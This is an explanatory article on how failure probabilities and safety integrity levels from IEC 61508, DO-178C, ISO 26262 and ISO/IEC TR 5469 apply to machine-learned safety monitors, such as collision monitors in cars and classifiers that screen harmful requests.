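# Quantified Failure Rates for Machine-Learned Safety Monitors

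## What does it mean to give a safety monitor a failure rate?

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system and triggers a protective action when it detects danger. Examples include a pressure switch that shuts a valve and a light curtain that stops an industrial press when a hand crosses it. Engineers also call such components safety kernels, checkers, guardian agents, safety bags and emergency layers, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025).

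Functional safety is the engineering discipline that covers such devices when they contain electronics or software. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in 1998 and last revised in 2010. IEC (2026) closed the vote on the third edition's general requirements on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The standard sets a numerical limit on how often each safety function may fail when needed. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers should adapt methods from functional safety.

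Older monitors apply a rule that an engineer wrote. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone, whose monitor compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. Nobody can write a comparable rule for "there is a pedestrian in this camera image" or "this request would help someone make a weapon". Learned monitors, whose detection rules come from training data, handle such cases. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes these data-driven monitors as learning statistical patterns and using them to flag likely failures. Whether a learned monitor can be given a failure rate depends first on what the rate measures.

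### Demands, missed detections and false alarms

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a type of safety monitor for self-driving cars. The car's planning software proposes a trajectory. The monitor reads the car's speed, the tracks of nearby objects and the proposed trajectory, and returns either "allow" or "intervene". If it intervenes, a simpler fallback system takes over and brakes. A similar monitor for an AI model is a classifier that reads each request or draft answer and blocks those that could do serious harm.

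A demand is an occasion when the monitor should act. For the car, it is a proposal that would end in a collision, and for the classifier, it is a harmful request. Failing to act on a demand is a missed detection, or false negative. Acting when there is no demand is a false alarm, or false positive.

In IEC 61508, a missed detection is a dangerous failure and a false alarm is a safe one. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, illustrate the difference with a shutdown valve. Failing to close is dangerous, while closing for no reason interrupts production but does not compromise safety. The label "safe" suits a car less well, since a false alarm that triggers hard braking on a clear motorway can cause a crash. The standard's failure measures count only dangerous failures, so a monitor that intervened at every decision would score perfectly on them but be unusable.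 An assessor therefore needs the false alarm rate as well.

Published figures exist for both errors, but most come from small tests. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a runtime monitor for a pedestrian-detection network caught 29 of 31 failures that the network itself gave no sign of, a miss rate of 6.5%. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios. For digital screening, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites a rate of 12.24% for how often leading language models with no dedicated monitor failed to flag out-of-domain requests when nobody was trying to fool them. Not every out-of-domain request is dangerous, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often a screen would miss real harm.

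### From failure probability to accidents

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function fails when a demand arrives. It converts into risk by one multiplication:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) considers a function with a PFD of 0.005 that faces one demand a year. It may fail once in 200 demands, so the hazardous event gets past it about once in 200 years. The reciprocal of the PFD, here 200, is the risk reduction factor. This calculation treats every missed demand as an accident, which is pessimistic wherever a second layer of protection or luck can still prevent the harm.

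The demand rate matters as much as the PFD. Suppose a screening classifier has a PFD of 0.01, twice that of Lundteigen's function, and receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. Ten would get through each day, or 3,650 a year.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and Lundteigen gives the bands as follows.

| SIL | PFD, for functions in low demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH), for high or continuous demand |
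|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns divide at an average of one demand a year. A function that averages fewer is in low-demand mode, and its target is a PFD. If a function averages one or more, or runs continuously as part of normal operation, its target is the dangerous failure rate per hour (PFH). A car's monitor and a request classifier both receive demands far more often than once a year, so the hourly column applies to both.

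One failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, puts SIL 4 at one failure every 100,000 years. IEC's *SIST EN 61508-4:2011* (2011), the part of the standard that defines its terms, sets 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest targets for any single safety system. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while railway signalling depends on it.

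Besides a numerical band, each SIL has requirements for hardware architecture, software development, procedures and tools, and these get stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A monitor with a measured PFD of 0.005 falls inside the SIL 2 band, but it does not have SIL 2 unless its makers have also met the SIL 2 requirements.

### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

Functional safety divides failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from wear or physical damage, such as a corroded contact or a burnt-out sensor. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) summarises the standard's meaning as "your kit breaks". Manufacturers can measure the rate at which large numbers of similar parts break. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or training, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia,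 the IEC's vocabulary, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Examples of such faults are a braking threshold set too low and a training set with no pictures of pedestrians at night. Replacing the circuit board fixes neither, because the new board runs the same program.

IEC 61508 treats all software failures as systematic, and a learned monitor is software. Once its developers freeze its weights, the same input gives the same output, so the monitor misses a particular dangerous scene either every time or never. Chance may therefore seem to play no part, and a failure probability for such a program may seem meaningless. The standard's position that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified seems to support this.

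The conclusion does not follow. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program's response to a given input is fixed, but which inputs it receives is a matter of chance, so failures also occur by chance. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the same mechanism for any systematic fault. Someone makes a mistake, and it stays unnoticed in the system until some condition triggers a failure, so the failure occurs at random if the condition does.

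Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes this as a formula. Let x stand for one possible demand. Let P(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the monitor fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

with the sum running over all possible demands. The probabilities P(x) make up the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a component meets in service. The PFD is thus the total weight of the failing demands under the operational profile. An assessor is uncertain about both halves of the sum, because nobody has a full list of the demands on which the monitor fails and nobody knows which demands the future will bring.

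Suppose 0.5% of the dangerous scenes a car meets happen at night on unlit roads, and its monitor misses all of these and no others. Its PFD is 0.005. If the same car is sold with the same software in a region where 10% of dangerous scenes happen at night on unlit roads, its PFD there is 0.1, twenty times higher. A failure probability therefore applies to a monitor under a particular pattern of use, and a certificate that doesn't state that pattern is incomplete.

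The formula also shows why finding a fault is different from measuring a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a toy safety monitor that takes whole numbers as input, with small numbers far more common than large ones. The fault can occur only on inputs of 50 or more. Those inputs have a combined probability of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.0057, so the fault affects at most 0.6% of inputs. A tester who finds one failing input has proved that the monitor can fail, but still doesn't know the total probability of all the failing inputs.

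Counting faults is no better, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

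Some learned monitors are random, such as a language model that samples its verdict. Ray and Thakkar treat the random seed as one more input, so the same sum still applies.

Safety engineers already use this reasoning for learned components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system for aircraft, in which a trained detector looks for a sign in camera images. The paper defines the detector's failure probability as the long-run share of wrong responses to random images. It then enters that probability in a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to combine component failures, as if the detector were a part that wears out. This assumes that each image has the same independent chance of a miss, but a detector that cannot recognise a particular sign may well miss it in every frame.

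IEC 61508 formally defines PFD as unavailability, the probability that the system is unable to perform its function when a demand comes. This makes sense for hardware, since a valve may have seized months before it is needed. But software that responds wrongly was available all along, and the chapter on modes of operation concludes that its probability of failure per demand and the standard's average PFD "cannot strictly be compared". That seems too strong, because a note to the standard's definition also counts failures caused by the demand itself, and a monitor's failure on an input it cannot classify fits that description. For a learned monitor, the probability of failure per demand is the quantity of interest.

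### Choosing the denominator

A failure rate is a fraction whose denominator is easy to get wrong. Salako and Muhammad work through an example log of 50,000 decisions by the car's monitor, of which 49,996 were correct, 2 were false alarms and 2 were missed detections. They count every decision as a demand, which is a reasonable convention for assessing a classifier and makes the probability of a missed detection 2 in 50,000, or 4 in 100,000.

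For a SIL, though, a demand is an occasion that calls for action, and the road was clear in most of those 50,000 moments. If we assume that only 200 of them were demands, the monitor missed 2 out of 200, and its PFD is 1 in 100.

In the low-demand column, 4 in 100,000 falls in the band for SIL 4, and 1 in 100 falls in the band for SIL 1, the weakest level. Both figures come from the same log and the same monitor, and the three-level gap comes entirely from counting the easy decisions in the first. A SIL for low-demand mode refers to the second figure, failures per true demand.

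A car's monitor is in high-demand mode, where SILs are defined by failures per hour, so an assessor needs to know how long the log ran. If the monitor decided once a second, 50,000 decisions took just under 14 hours. Two missed detections in that time is a rate of 0.14 per hour, about 14,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The monitor would have faced a little over 14 demands an hour, and at that rate even SIL 1 would require a PFD below 7 in 10 million.

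| Denominator | Figure from the same log | Nearest reading in the SIL table |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 decisions | 0.00004 per decision | None, though it resembles a SIL 4 PFD |
| 200 true demands | 0.01 per demand | SIL 1, low demand |
| 13.9 hours | 0.14 per hour | Worse than SIL 1, high demand |

Accuracy, the usual headline figure for a classifier, is the share of all decisions that are correct. With 200 demands among 50,000 decisions, a monitor that always answered "allow" would miss every demand and still be right 99.6% of the time. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy and that this falls short of the hourly failure rates for railway SILs. That conclusion is probably right, but the two figures cannot be compared directly. To convert one into the other, an engineer would need to know how many images the system judges in an hour,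 how many of those show an obstacle, and how many misses in a row amount to a failure to brake.

Deciding what counts as one demand takes judgement too. Salako and Muhammad give a synthetic extract of six consecutive decisions in which the distance to an object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. The monitor should have intervened at three of the six, and it missed the last of those three. If each decision that required intervention is a demand, the monitor failed on one demand in three. If the whole approach is a single demand, the monitor arguably did not fail, because it had already intervened four decisions before the miss.

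Logs also do not identify the true demands. Analysts can see what happened after the monitor allowed a manoeuvre, but when it intervened, they cannot see what would have happened otherwise. A car that braked and stayed safe might have been safe anyway. Salako and Muhammad propose reconstructing what would have happened if the car had not braked, usually by simulation, and they accept that the result depends on the model. Request classifiers present the same difficulty, because nobody sees what a blocked request would have led to.

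### Claim and confidence

Even with the right denominator, 2 missed detections in 200 demands do not establish that the PFD is 0.01. A monitor with a PFD of 0.02 could easily produce the same result by chance. An assessor therefore states two numbers: a claim, which is an upper bound on the failure probability, and a confidence, which is how sure the assessor is that the bound holds. Zhao distinguishes the claim, which describes the system's behaviour, from the confidence, which describes uncertainty in the assessment.

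In classical statistics, confidence in a claim depends on how unlikely the test result would be if the claim were false. If the true PFD were exactly 0.02, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer misses in 200 independent demands would be 24%, so the confidence that the PFD is below 0.02 is 76%. The same test result gives a different confidence level for each bound on the PFD.

| Claim: the PFD is below | Confidence, from 2 misses in 200 demands |
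|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.02 | 76% |
| 0.031 | 95% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

An assessor can claim a lower PFD by accepting less confidence, or gain confidence by claiming a higher one, so a claim means little unless its confidence is stated. On this evidence, "PFD below 0.01" is more likely to mislead than "PFD below 0.1", although it sounds better. The SIL table specifies only the claim, not the confidence. The same caution applies when judging that a program has exceeded a limit. Ray and Thakkar point out that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself show that a program has exceeded a limit of 0.001.

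Zhao gives an example of a claim with both numbers, for a customer-support chatbot. The operator accepts a version of the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%. The claim specifies a population of users, a unit of use, a kind of failure, a bound and a confidence level. A monitor with 2 misses in 200 demands would fail a test of that form because its 95% upper bound is 3.1%, even though its estimated failure rate is 1%. Lowering that bound would take more demands.

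## How do safety standards treat ordinary software?

Developers of ordinary safety software rarely have to run such tests. Instead, they show that they followed prescribed working practices. Under IEC 61508, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets a numerical target, and the software that carries out the function takes on the same SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that the software must then meet its own reliability target, but the standard does not require anyone to show that it does. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had shown this to an assessor's satisfaction, although they thought it should be routine.

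### Hardware by calculation, software by practice

Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures. Suppose a shutdown valve seizes once in a million hours on average, and only a yearly test reveals it. A year has 8,760 hours, and a valve that seizes between two tests stays seized for half the interval on average. Its average probability of failure on demand is about 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044, which lies in the SIL 2 band. If that is too high, engineers can test the valve more often or fit a second one.

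Software has no wear rate to put into such a formula, so the standard specifies how rigorously developers must work, in four grades called systematic capability (SC 1 to SC 4). A component's systematic capability is the confidence that it has few enough systematic faults to serve in a function of the matching SIL. A monitor for a SIL 2 function therefore needs hardware whose calculated PFD fits the SIL 2 band and software with SC 2.

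The standard does not combine hardware and software failures into one number. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes that the numerical requirements apply to whole safety functions and concern random failures, and that the standard has no explicit numerical requirement for software. If a monitor's circuit board has a calculated PFD of 0.004, that figure stays the same however many faults its program has.

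A component can gain systematic capability by three routes. Its developers can follow the standard's requirements from the start, or they can argue from a record of successful use, a route known as "proven in use". For software that already exists, an assessor can instead examine how its developers built and checked it. Most of the standard's software requirements apply to the first route.

### What each SIL requires

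Part 3 of the standard lists techniques for every stage of software development and marks each one as recommended (R) or highly recommended (HR) at each SIL. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and get the assessor's agreement. These are some of the entries in the 2010 edition.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
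| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal methods (mathematical notation) for the requirements | – | R | R | HR |
| Probabilistic testing, at final validation | – | R | R | HR |

Only probabilistic testing, the last entry, produces a failure probability. It is one of dozens of techniques, and developers can omit it below SIL 4 without special justification. Most of the others require code that a person wrote and can read, so they don't suit a trained network's weights.

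Developers must also verify each stage against the one before, such as the design against the requirements and the code against the design. The process ends with a functional safety assessment, which requires a more independent assessor at higher SILs. At SIL 1 the assessor need only be a different person from the developers. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 a separate organisation. Where SILs 2 and 3 give two options, the stricter one applies to novel or complex designs. The draft general requirements for the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), also set minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and audit.

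The technique lists leave a lot to interpretation. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, complained that some of their labels are too general and others too specific. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of methods for specifying, analysing and generating programs, whereas "reliability block diagrams" is a single calculation. Two developers could both report using formal methods after doing very different amounts of work, so the same SC does not guarantee the same software quality.

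### The same split in aircraft and cars

Civil aviation divides the problem in the same way. Safety engineers classify each way an aircraft function can fail by its consequences. The limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in 10⁹ flight hours, and engineers use fault trees to show that combinations of hardware failures stay below it. Software gets a level from A to E based on how severe the consequences of its failure would be. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. At higher levels, someone other than the developer must verify more of the objectives.

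These levels carry no failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", and that safety assessments cannot use rates based on software levels as they use hardware rates. A fault tree for a flight-control computer can therefore assign a probability to a failed processor or power supply, but not to a software error. Leaving software errors out of the calculation has the same effect as setting their probability to zero.

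The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour prompted an early protest. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall their paraphrase of the position of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C: a very low failure probability is necessary, but nobody can prove it in practice, so certification will use some other, insufficient method. They add that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

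ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, the strictest. For ASIL D, the target rate of random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software, the standard has tables of recommended methods much like those in IEC 61508, with stronger recommendations at higher levels, but it sets no target failure rate. A carmaker can fully document an ASIL D braking function without estimating how often its software will be wrong.

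### Annex D, the statistical exception

IEC 61508 contains one method for deriving a failure rate for software. The method, given in Annex D of Part 7, applies to programs with a history of use and is guidance rather than a requirement. It uses two standard models of random events.

For software that acts on demand, the model is a Bernoulli process, a series of tosses of the same biased coin. Each demand fails with probability p, whatever happened on the demands before it. The chance that the first failure comes on demand number k is

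(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · p

and the average wait for a failure is 1/p demands. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.001, a run of 3,000 successes would have a chance of about 5%, so an assessor who sees such a run can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001.

For software that runs continuously, the model is a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the average time to failure is 1/λ. Both processes are memoryless, meaning that a long run without failure does not change how likely the next failure is.

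The mathematics is simple but applies only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require that the program's response depend on its current input and not on anything left over from earlier ones. The probability of failure must stay constant. Someone must have detected and recorded every past failure, including any that another fault masked. Future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and no unnoticed feature of the environment may affect the result.

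They give examples of how easily a developer can break the last two conditions. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The history would not contain that combination, so if it occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail at a rate the history could not predict. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning (GPS), but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

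Assessors told Ladkin that many developers skip these checks and want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records to conclude that their software is good enough for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood think this generally won't work, and they criticize Annex D for not clearly stating what an assessor must establish first. The evidence that the practice is common is anecdotal, but their main example shows what goes wrong.

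A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system that has logged 10⁸ hours without a failure of that function. By the formula alone, this is more than enough to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. But an operating system accumulates internal state from startup to shutdown, so its hours are not independent trials. The natural trial is a whole session, and its input is the ordered sequence of everything the system received. Such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin concludes that a proof of reliability along these lines "looks close to infeasible", although Annex D describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

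Statistical inference requires past and future inputs to come from the same distribution, and the difficulty is showing that they do. This argument is too strict where Ladkin and Littlewood say that exactly the same small set of past inputs would have to occur in future. If that were necessary, nobody could test an image classifier, because no camera image ever recurs exactly.

Other kinds of software meet the conditions much better. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of some nuclear protection systems, which read plant data over a short period, act if necessary and then return to a fixed starting state, so each use is a fresh trial. A classifier with frozen weights that processes each image separately also has no memory of earlier inputs, so a learned monitor of this type could satisfy the condition that an operating system violates.

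Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical approach for most software. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it fails after 65,535 correct runs. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without fault for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Both programs break the conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood set, the first because it keeps state between runs and the second because the date affects its behaviour. The examples show how hard the conditions are to check, but they do not refute the approach where the conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor accept that it might suit a simple interlock with no internal state, so the disagreement is over how much software resembles one.

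Ladkin helped to rewrite Annex D for the next edition of the standard. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (Ladkin, 2022), a message to a system safety mailing list, he reported nearly universal agreement that the annex was not enough and a lot of disagreement about what to add. A German committee he set up in 2016 to work on the subject had broken up. In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 7, the annex is still guidance and has one heading for the conditions under which past operation is a guide to future use and another for examples of difficulties with the models.

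### Is PFDavg a probability of failure per demand?

The p in the Bernoulli model is a chance of failure per demand, whereas the standard's own measure, PFDavg, is an average unavailability. If τ is the time between tests and A(t) is the probability that the item is able to work at time t, then

PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − A(t)) dt

For the valve that seizes once in a million hours, this comes to about 0.0044 with yearly tests and 0.0022 with tests every six months. More frequent testing helps because each test finds seized valves and lets someone repair them. It doesn't help with a program that gives the wrong answer to certain inputs, because the program passes its routine test, stays in service and makes the same error the next time one of those inputs arrives.

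*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* argues from this difference that software failures on demand contribute nothing to PFDavg. A frozen program is unavailable until someone resets it, but the chapter treats most such states as design defects that developers should remove, for instance by adding a deadlock check. On this view, p is constant, while unavailability depends on test intervals and repair times.

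On the opposite reading, which rests on the standard's note about failures caused by the demand itself, p belongs inside the PFD. The choice of definition does not change how often the monitor fails. It misses a demand if its hardware is down, or if its hardware is working and its software gives the wrong answer. If U is the hardware's unavailability, and outages have nothing to do with which demands are difficult, then

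probability of failure on demand = U + (1 − U) · p

With U at 0.0044 and p at 0.01, the total is 0.014, which falls in the SIL 1 band. The hardware calculation alone would put the monitor in SIL 2. For a learned monitor, p will often be the larger term, so an assessor who reports only the PFDavg from the hardware formula leaves out most of the risk.

### From SIL practices to SIL numbers

A developer who cannot or does not measure p can only infer it from how the software was built. That inference depends on whether software built by SIL 2 practices can be assumed to fail on fewer than one demand in 100.

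Under the 2025 draft of IEC 61508, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but a developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the function's target failure measure "can be considered to be achieved". This rule provides no evidence of how often software built this way fails. DO-178C, by contrast, rules out inferring a failure rate from a software level.

Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement about how much dependability anyone could claim to have achieved by following the practices for a given SIL. They found the practices reasonable in principle but saw little hard evidence of how much they improve the chances of success. For example, nobody was collecting data on how often properties that developers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

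They also pointed out that good practice aims to avoid or remove faults, so following it is evidence that a program may contain no dangerous faults, but it is not direct evidence for a particular failure rate such as 0.01. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults but doesn't know how often it would fail if it had them. In the worst case a faulty program would fail every time, so the assessor can conclude only that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 10%, the weak end of SIL 1.

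The best case for relying on practices comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets are now flying and that, in nearly 30 years of service under DO-178B and DO-178C, no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because such software failed to implement its requirements. This record is strong evidence that the practices work in aviation, but it excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented dangerous requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. That exclusion would be hard to apply to a learned monitor because nobody wrote down its detection rule, so a faulty requirement and a faulty implementation look much the same.

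Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect would stop using numbers for design faults, because they consider them a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between two sets of practices requires some argument about which one leads to fewer accidents, and that such an argument is about probabilities. They seem right, because an operator still needs a number to decide whether a monitor is good enough to guard a particular hazard.

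The third edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to settle the matter. The vote on its software part has closed, and IEC (2026) lists the part as still in development. The new part clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) its software has achieved. It also incorporates a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. These changes make it clearer which level of rigour a developer has reached, but they provide no data linking that level to a failure rate.

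## What do standards require of machine-learned components?

Most of the software practices that safety standards require assume that people wrote down what a program should do and then wrote code to match. Nobody does either for a trained model. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, though its committee is reviewing that entry. Standards bodies and lawmakers have since begun to cover AI, but their main documents set no failure rate for a learned component.

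### Why the older rules fit badly

A developer of ordinary safety software can trace each part of the code back to a specification. TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains that in machine learning the choice of training data largely replaces the specification. Suppose the safety goal is to detect every pedestrian on the road. Defining everything that counts as a pedestrian is hard, and the report gives a person in a wheelchair as a difficult case. The training pictures define "pedestrian" only implicitly, so an assessor has no written requirement for checking how the model treats people in wheelchairs.

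Developers of a learned monitor also cannot fix one problem at a time. In ordinary safety software, each identified risk has its own countermeasure, and engineers keep these separate so that they can test each one. If developers add night-time pictures to a learned monitor's training data to reduce misses at night, retraining changes the same weights that handle daytime scenes and may make the monitor worse by day. A network's decisions can even depend on the order of its training data. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) cites work by Ross Anderson's group, which found this in networks in public use. A failure rate measured on one version of a monitor therefore does not apply to a retrained version, even if the data are the same.

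Structural tests lose much of their value too. Running every branch of a hand-written program exercises every rule its author wrote. But a neural network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so processing a single image may execute nearly all of its code and reveal little about how it will handle the next one. TR 5469 assesses how well each technique in Part 3 of IEC 61508 suits AI.

| Technique in IEC 61508 | Use on a trained model, according to TR 5469 |
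|---|---|
| Tests that execute every statement or branch | Possible on the code that describes the model, but less informative than usual |
| Static analysis | Works for the supporting libraries, harder for the model |
| Coding standards | Work for the supporting libraries, very difficult for the model |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly possible for a whole AI system |
| Black-box testing | Applicable |
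| Probabilistic testing | Applicable |

Most techniques that examine the inside of a program work poorly for trained models, but those that need only inputs and outputs still apply. Probabilistic testing, which developers of ordinary software can skip below SIL 4, is therefore much more important for a trained model. The judgement that stateless design is "not appropriate" for AI looks wrong, because a classifier with frozen weights that classifies each image separately keeps no state.

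Some error is also normal after good training. TR 5469 states, "What is in the data is likely learned, but not always perfectly." When an ordinary program fails, someone made a mistake that developers can look for and correct, but a detector that misses one pedestrian in 500 may have no identifiable mistake in its code, data or training. Rules for finding and removing faults don't help much with such misses, and the assessor still needs to know how often the monitor will miss.

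### TR 5469 and its successor

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 as guidance, so it contains no binding requirements. Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

The report divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology, such as a simple linear function with parameters set by hand, entirely under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards are not sufficient on their own, but additional methods can reduce the remaining risk enough. For Class III, no known method would reduce the risk enough. One component can span several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

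A separate scale of usage levels, from A to D, describes the AI's role. A learned monitor that can trigger a protective action by itself is at level A1. AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, for instance by changing how often demands arise, is at level C. At every level except D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function, developers may train the model only during development. Any failure-rate claim requires this restriction, because a monitor that kept learning in service would differ from the tested version.

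One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a learned monitor. A mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the robot if it finds one. The example places the network in Class II because methods exist for each property it needs, such as robustness and verifiability. Developers are to assess performance with measures for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and the full data set, and to relate these measures to the criteria in existing sensor standards. The example doesn't give a required value for any measure or show how to convert pixel errors into missed stops.

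TR 5469 allows numerical targets. Developers who use probabilistic testing are to define a target probability and a test set for measuring the actual probability, and the amount of test data depends partly on the risk reduction they need. The report gives no target figure and no rule for choosing one, but it holds that a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI. A learned monitor in a SIL 2 function should therefore meet the SIL 2 band like any other component.

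According to the report, such tests can give developers a statistical confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs, but "no hard upper bound". The same limit applies outside AI, because any failure rate estimated from a sample holds only with some level of confidence. The interval is valid only if the test data are similar enough to the data encountered in service.

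The report suggests including more rare events in the data where they would do great harm, in proportion to their risk. This helps developers train the monitor and find its weaknesses, but it could mislead an assessor, because the miss rate on such a test set is not the PFD. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of demands at night and 0.1% by day, and 5% of its demands in service come at night. Its PFD is about 0.006. On a test set where half the demands come at night, it would miss about 5% of them overall, more than eight times the PFD. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the results if they know how common night-time demands are in service.

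Most of the remaining guidance concerns working practices, in steps of increasing rigour. At a low level of requirements, the test data should include some examples of each major risk factor. At a middle level, the data should cover pairs of the most relevant factors, such as darkness combined with rain. At a high level, developers set a stricter coverage standard to match the severity of the risk. The technique lists in IEC 61508 follow the same pattern and have the same weakness, which is that no data link a step to a failure rate.

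ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it. DIN, the German standards body, states on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, that Part 1 contains requirements and is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, records in *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* that committee voting on Part 3 closed in April 2026.

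The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on TS 22440. In the draft scope published by BSI, the standard applies to Class I software directly and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440, and it makes no provision for Class III. If this wording survives, developers of neural-network monitors will have an explicit route to compliance, and most of the rules specific to machine learning will be in TS 22440. The published scopes of Parts 1 and 3 of TS 22440 mention properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, but not failure rates.

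Another ISO and IEC project is more relevant. Genorma's November 2024 listing, *ISO/IEC NP TS 25570*, describes a proposed specification with metrics and a statistical procedure for assessing the reliability of AI systems. The specification would cover how to measure reliability, but not how much is enough.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A camera network without such faults can still miss a stop sign because it was never good enough at recognising faded signs. ISO 21448 covers these "functional insufficiencies", which matter most for functions that depend on cameras, lidar or radar, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds rules for AI and is meant to be used with both older standards.

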